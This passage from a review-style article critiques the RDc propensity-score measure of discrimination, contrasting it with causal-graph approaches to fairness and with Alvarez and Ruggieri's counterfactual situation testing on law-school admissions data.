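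The result with revealing characteristics matters most for RDc, which has no outcome model to compensate when the weights become extreme. The Crime data may well produce extreme weights, since the preprint used 48 covariates for fewer than 2,000 communities despite warning against using too many. Extreme weights may also help explain why the correction on Crime went in the opposite direction from the one on Adult, but the preprint does not report the weights needed to check this.

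Ogura and Takeda's results apply only partly to RDc. Their weighted estimate adjusts both groups and uses all 2,000 people, whereas RDc adjusts only the unprotected group and uses 15 neighbours. Their outcome was also a number rather than a yes-or-no decision. They applied their models to the Adult dataset too, choosing the explanatory characteristics as Qureshi and colleagues had, but conceded that they could not calculate the true discrimination in real data.

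### Later use

Qureshi and colleagues promised in the preprint to put their code and data on a website. RDc does not seem to have been independently replicated, and later researchers have mostly used the propensity score without the rest of the method. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) applies propensity score matching to the data on which developers test models for fairness. A considerable share of the test records had no comparable record in the other group. Testing a model on a selected subset usually changed its performance by less than 2%, but changed its fairness scores drastically. The same shortage of comparable people would affect RDc, which returns a number unless the analyst sets a maximum distance and checks how many neighbours remain.

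Ruggieri has not yet combined the two approaches. Alvarez and Ruggieri cite the 2020 article and say they plan to explore propensity score matching as one way to measure similarity, but their experiments use the same distance measure as the 2011 neighbour search.

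## What the measure identifies, and the turn to causal models of fairness

In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male applicants and 34% of female applicants to graduate study (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning*, 2022). Adjusting for department removes or reverses the gap, because women applied more often to the crowded departments. Qureshi and colleagues introduce their 2020 article with this case. They call department a confounder because it correlates with both gender and admission, and they conclude that gender discrimination did not occur.

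But a confounder has to influence group membership or its recorded pattern, and nobody becomes a woman by choosing a department. The arrow runs the other way:

sex → department → admission

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in drawing the Berkeley case as a causal graph. Department is a mediator in this graph, since sex influences which department people apply to and department influences admission. Someone has to decide whether that justifies the gap in admission rates. They call a variable "resolving" if the protected trait influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads to it from the trait without passing through a resolving variable. If department is resolving, only a direct arrow from sex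 to admission would count against Berkeley, and the departmental figures show little sign of one that harmed women. If department is not resolving, the university still has to justify the ten-point gap.

Two universities with Berkeley's figures could have identical admissions records even if women at one prefer the crowded departments, while advisers at the other steer women towards them to keep places elsewhere for men. RDc with department in the propensity score would be close to zero at both.

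### Marital status, occupation and hours

The same problem affects the results on Adult, where the 2016 preprint put marital status, age, occupation and weekly hours into the score. The 2020 article uses working hours as its example of a confounder, since women may work fewer hours and shorter hours bring lower pay. But if women work shorter hours because they do more of the childcare, or because employers offer them part-time posts, hours are a mediator, and comparing men and women with equal hours removes part of the disadvantage from the estimate. Occupation raises the same difficulty. Age does not, because sex hardly affects a person's age, so any link between the two probably comes from who is in the data.

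Because Qureshi and colleagues select covariates by correlation, their procedure admits confounders and mediators alike.

What RDc estimates when the covariates are mediators is easiest to see for a whole dataset, where the weighting amounts to

RDc = women's refusal rate − sum over x of (share of women with characteristics x) × (refusal rate of men with x)

The sum is the rate at which women would be refused if they kept their own characteristics and the decision maker treated them as men. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, measure direct discrimination with the same difference, but use acceptance rates instead of refusal rates. RDc is therefore at best a direct effect, the part of a trait's effect that does not pass through the mediators in the score. Effects through any mediator the analyst omits still count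 as direct. If an employer turned down short people and the data did not include height, it would appear to discriminate directly against women, although a court would probably treat a height rule as indirect discrimination.

Even this reading requires that no unrecorded variable influences both a mediator and the decision. Suppose that only highly motivated women get a truck licence, while half of the men with licences are highly motivated. A company ignores sex and refuses 10% of motivated licence holders and 50% of the others. It will refuse 10% of the women with licences and 30% of the men. RDc among licence holders is −0.20, so the company seems to favour women. The same bias could conceal real discrimination against women of up to 20 percentage points.

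Qureshi and colleagues have a short reply to the charge that they overlook mediators, writing in the 2020 article that "we deal only with direct discrimination". They acknowledge that causal graphs can also separate out indirect discrimination and the influence of common causes. Their limit is reasonable, since European law does not in principle allow an employer to justify direct discrimination. But this limit does not support their verdict on Berkeley, because a direct effect near zero would show only that admissions staff treated men and women alike within departments.

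Zhang and colleagues give an idea of how much a direct measure can miss. In the Adult dataset, they estimated the direct effect of sex on high income at 0.025 and the effect through marital status at 0.175. Their threshold for discrimination was 0.05, which they took from British legislation of 1975, so they found no direct discrimination but a large indirect effect. In Dutch census data from 2001, with occupation as the outcome, they found the reverse, a direct effect of 0.220 and an effect through marital status of 0.001.

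The 0.175 is open to doubt. Most men in Adult are married and most women are not, which cannot be true of a whole population in which men and women marry each other. Much of the link between sex and marriage must therefore come from which people entered the dataset rather than from an effect of sex. The 0.025 is also hard to reconcile with the preprint, whose tree gave an average RDc of 20.2% for unmarried women and −1.2% for married ones. Those averages would combine to 2.5% only if about one woman in six were unmarried. Zhang and colleagues reduced every column to two values, which may explain some of the difference, but the comparison adds to the suspicion that the preprint's figures are too high.

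### What records alone cannot settle

Around the time of the preprint, fairness researchers were turning from comparisons of rates to causal models. Kilbertus and colleagues describe this as a change from asking which statistical criterion of fairness is correct to asking what researchers are prepared to assume about how the data came about. RDc belongs partly to each approach, because it is meant to measure a causal effect but is calculated only from how often each combination of group, characteristics and decision occurs in the records. Kilbertus and colleagues call criteria calculated this way observational.

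They proved that, even when everyone agrees which variables are resolving, no observational criterion can determine in general whether the most accurate predictor that could be built from the data shows unresolved discrimination. The proof uses two causal graphs that can generate the same data, only one of which has an unresolved path from the trait to the prediction. Any number calculated from the data, including RDc, must therefore be the same for both graphs.

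One condition weakens the theorem's force for ordinary records. The two graphs can produce the same data only if at least one of them violates "faithfulness", the assumption that variables are statistically independent only where the arrows imply it. Two influences that exactly cancel would violate it. Where faithfulness holds, data can sometimes reveal unresolved discrimination. Kilbertus and colleagues reply that violations arise naturally when people design predictors, because a designer may tune a model until unwanted influences cancel. An exact cancellation seems less likely in a company's past hiring decisions. The example of the two imaginary universities is a more practical worry for users of RDc, because it requires no cancellation, only a disagreement about what department choice means.

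### What an expert has to supply

Methods based on causal graphs deal with this by requiring more information at the start. Qureshi and colleagues discuss one by Bonchi and others, which learns a network of causes from the records. An analyst normally specifies which characteristics come earlier in life, so that the network cannot show, for instance, low income as a cause of a person's sex. Qureshi and colleagues object that the network becomes impractical when the data contain many distinct values.

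Zhang and colleagues also learn their graph from data, guided by an expert's ordering of the attributes in time. For the Adult dataset, they put sex, age, race and native country first, education and marital status second, and everything else third. The user must then name the attributes that cannot justify a decision. In their loan example, race can affect the outcome directly, through postcode, or through income. They treat the direct path as direct discrimination, the path through postcode as indirect discrimination, and the path through income as explainable, because a lender has good reason to consider income. If the user also named income as unjustified, the verdict would change even though the data had not. Binkyte and colleagues likewise want experts to correct the learned graph and to separate the mediators that justify a difference from those that are only proxies for the protected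 trait.

Counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and others proposed in 2017, is the most demanding of these definitions. A model satisfies it if each person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to a different group. To work out how the person's other characteristics would then have differed, an analyst needs a full structural causal model, with an equation for every characteristic that group membership affects. Kilbertus and colleagues call this person-by-person modelling "a delicate task".

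By comparison, RDc needs only a list of covariates, and the computation it requires grows in proportion to their number. Qureshi and colleagues rightly count this as an advantage for data with many columns. But whoever picks the covariates still decides which differences between women and men the comparison adjusts for, and the method doesn't require them to justify that choice.

### Race as a treatment

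The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to measuring discrimination as an effect of race. She writes, in a passage quoted in *Mutatis Mutandis* (Álvarez and Ruggieri, 2024), that this approach "misrepresents what race is and how it produces effects in the world". On her view, race is a social category that shapes people's opportunities and how others interpret their characteristics, so it is incoherent to imagine a white person who is otherwise identical to a given Black applicant. If she is right, it is unclear what RDc estimates when the protected trait is race, because the people in the comparison group stand in for such a person. Qureshi and colleagues list this debate among the limitations in their 2020 article but do not take a side.

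One response is to study something easier to change than race. Kilbertus and colleagues separate the trait from proxies such as a person's name, which an experimenter can alter on a CV. Studying the proxy makes the causal question clearer but narrower, since it leaves out all the effects of race on the applicant before the CV was written.

Another option is to drop the causal claim. Li and Li (2022), in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, argue that the scores can be used for "controlled descriptive comparisons" between groups whose membership nobody can manipulate. Such a comparison measures how far outcomes differ between groups after weighting balances the chosen characteristics. It involves no potential outcomes, so it doesn't have to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding or that one person's treatment leaves others unaffected, but it still requires the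 groups to overlap in those characteristics.

This is probably the safest way to read RDc, but it does not correct for bad weights. Li and Li compared the medical spending of 9,830 White and 1,446 Asian adults in a 2009 American survey, using weights to make the groups similar in health. Weights of the same form as those in RDc gave a difference of $2,310 a year, with a standard error of $1,054, but left some characteristics badly unbalanced because many people had scores near 1. Overlap weights, the alternative that Li and colleagues proposed, balanced the averages exactly and gave a difference of $1,227, with a standard error of $220.

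A descriptive reading still requires a choice of covariates. Li and Li used the US Institute of Medicine's definition of health care disparity, which allows for differences in health and patients' preferences but counts differences due to income or insurance as part of the disparity. They therefore balanced health and then used a further adjustment to restore each group's original social and economic position. They needed the definition to decide which differences to remove, because correlations in the survey could not have determined this.

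### Ruggieri's later comparators

Ruggieri himself moved towards structural causal models. In their 2025 article on counterfactual situation testing, Alvarez and Ruggieri cite the 2020 method among several that compare groups of similar people. They credit these methods with providing the kind of statistical evidence that courts use, but report the criticism that they take for granted the trait's influence on all other attributes. *Mutatis Mutandis*, which they revised in 2026, repeats the point in a survey of tools. (It also says that the 2020 method uses the propensity score in its distance function. In fact the score weights the neighbours' decisions and plays no part in choosing them.)

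The paper distinguishes two kinds of comparator, the real or imagined person whose treatment is compared with the complainant's. Clara, a researcher and mother, has published 12 papers and does not get tenure. Mike, who also has 12 papers, does not get it either. He is the *ceteris paribus* comparator, equal to her in everything except sex, and her claim fails if she is compared with him. Vincent has 18 papers and gets tenure. If motherhood reduced Clara's output by about six papers, she would have had about as many as Vincent without that burden. This makes him the *mutatis mutandis* comparator, the one with the appropriate adjustments made, and the comparison makes her claim look strong.

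RDc is a *ceteris paribus* measure. It gives most weight to the men whose characteristics are typical of women, whereas the later method compares a woman with men who resemble what she would have been like as a man. Álvarez and Ruggieri present this second comparator as their answer to Kohler-Hausmann, since it lets a person's other characteristics change along with race. It answers only part of her objection, because it still treats race as a variable to be switched in an equation. The 2025 article calls the second comparator clearly preferable if one regards the trait as a social construct, while the comparator paper denies any suggestion that it is better.

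Álvarez and Ruggieri's main example uses 21,790 applicants to American law schools, with real grades and test scores but a simulated admissions rule. The rule adds 0.6 times the grade average to 0.4 times the test score and admits anyone whose total is above 20.8. It ignores race and sex. In their causal model, both traits influence grades and test scores, by amounts they estimated with linear regression.

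For example, an invented non-white man has a grade average of 3.70 and a test score of 43. His total is 19.4, so the rule rejects him. The equations predict 2.99 and 33.16 for a non-white man, so he exceeds the predictions by 0.71 and 9.84. The method adds these surpluses to the predictions for a white man, 3.21 and 37.80. His counterfactual therefore has a grade average of 3.92, a test score of 47.64 and a total of 21.4, which is enough for admission. The program then compares the rejection rate among the *k* non-white applicants nearest to him with the rate among the *k* white applicants nearest to his counterfactual. Standard situation testing would use the applicants nearest to the man himself for both groups.

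The table shows how many people each method identified as possible victims of discrimination.

| | k = 25 | k = 50 | k = 100 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, standard | 40 | 61 | 64 | 108 |
| Race, counterfactual | 296 | 337 | 400 | 605 |
| Gender, standard | 117 | 229 | 258 | 492 |
| Gender, counterfactual | 106 | 253 | 296 | 605 |

For race at *k* = 50, the counterfactual method found more than five times as many cases as the standard method, although Álvarez and Ruggieri write that the number "almost triples". For gender the two methods differ little, and at *k* = 25 the standard method found more. The regression estimates explain this contrast between race and gender. Changing a non-white applicant's race in the equations adds about 2.0 points to the total, compared with only about 0.17 for changing a woman's sex. The 2025 article reports that the standard method also found more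 statistically significant gender cases at *k* = 15, with 57 against the counterfactual method's 43.

A higher count doesn't show that a method is better. The rule uses neither race nor sex, so any two applicants with the same grades and test score get the same decision, and the true amount of direct discrimination is zero. Every case that standard situation testing found must therefore come from imperfect matches. If the aim is to find direct discrimination, all 229 women counted at *k* = 50 are false positives.

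The counterfactual method looks for indirect discrimination, and its results depend heavily on the causal model. Since nothing in that model influences race, the estimated effect of race on test scores is essentially the average gap between the groups. The method adds that gap to every non-white applicant's test score and finds cases of discrimination where the addition lifts an applicant past the cut-off. If the estimate were halved, the addition would be about one point and would lift fewer applicants past the cut-off. Alvarez and Ruggieri concede that testing for indirect discrimination in a setting already known to be biased "sounds like a self-fulfilling prophecy". They answer that the test yields only *prima facie* evidence, and that a school could still justify its use of grades and test scores.

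The later method therefore requires a causal model that all sides accept. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that no ground truth exists for such a model. They assume that the model omits no common causes, an assumption they admit is difficult to test, and they rely on the people involved to agree on the model. That agreement may be hard to get in a lawsuit, because the complainant gains from a large estimated effect and the employer from a small one, and the records can fit both sides' models equally well.
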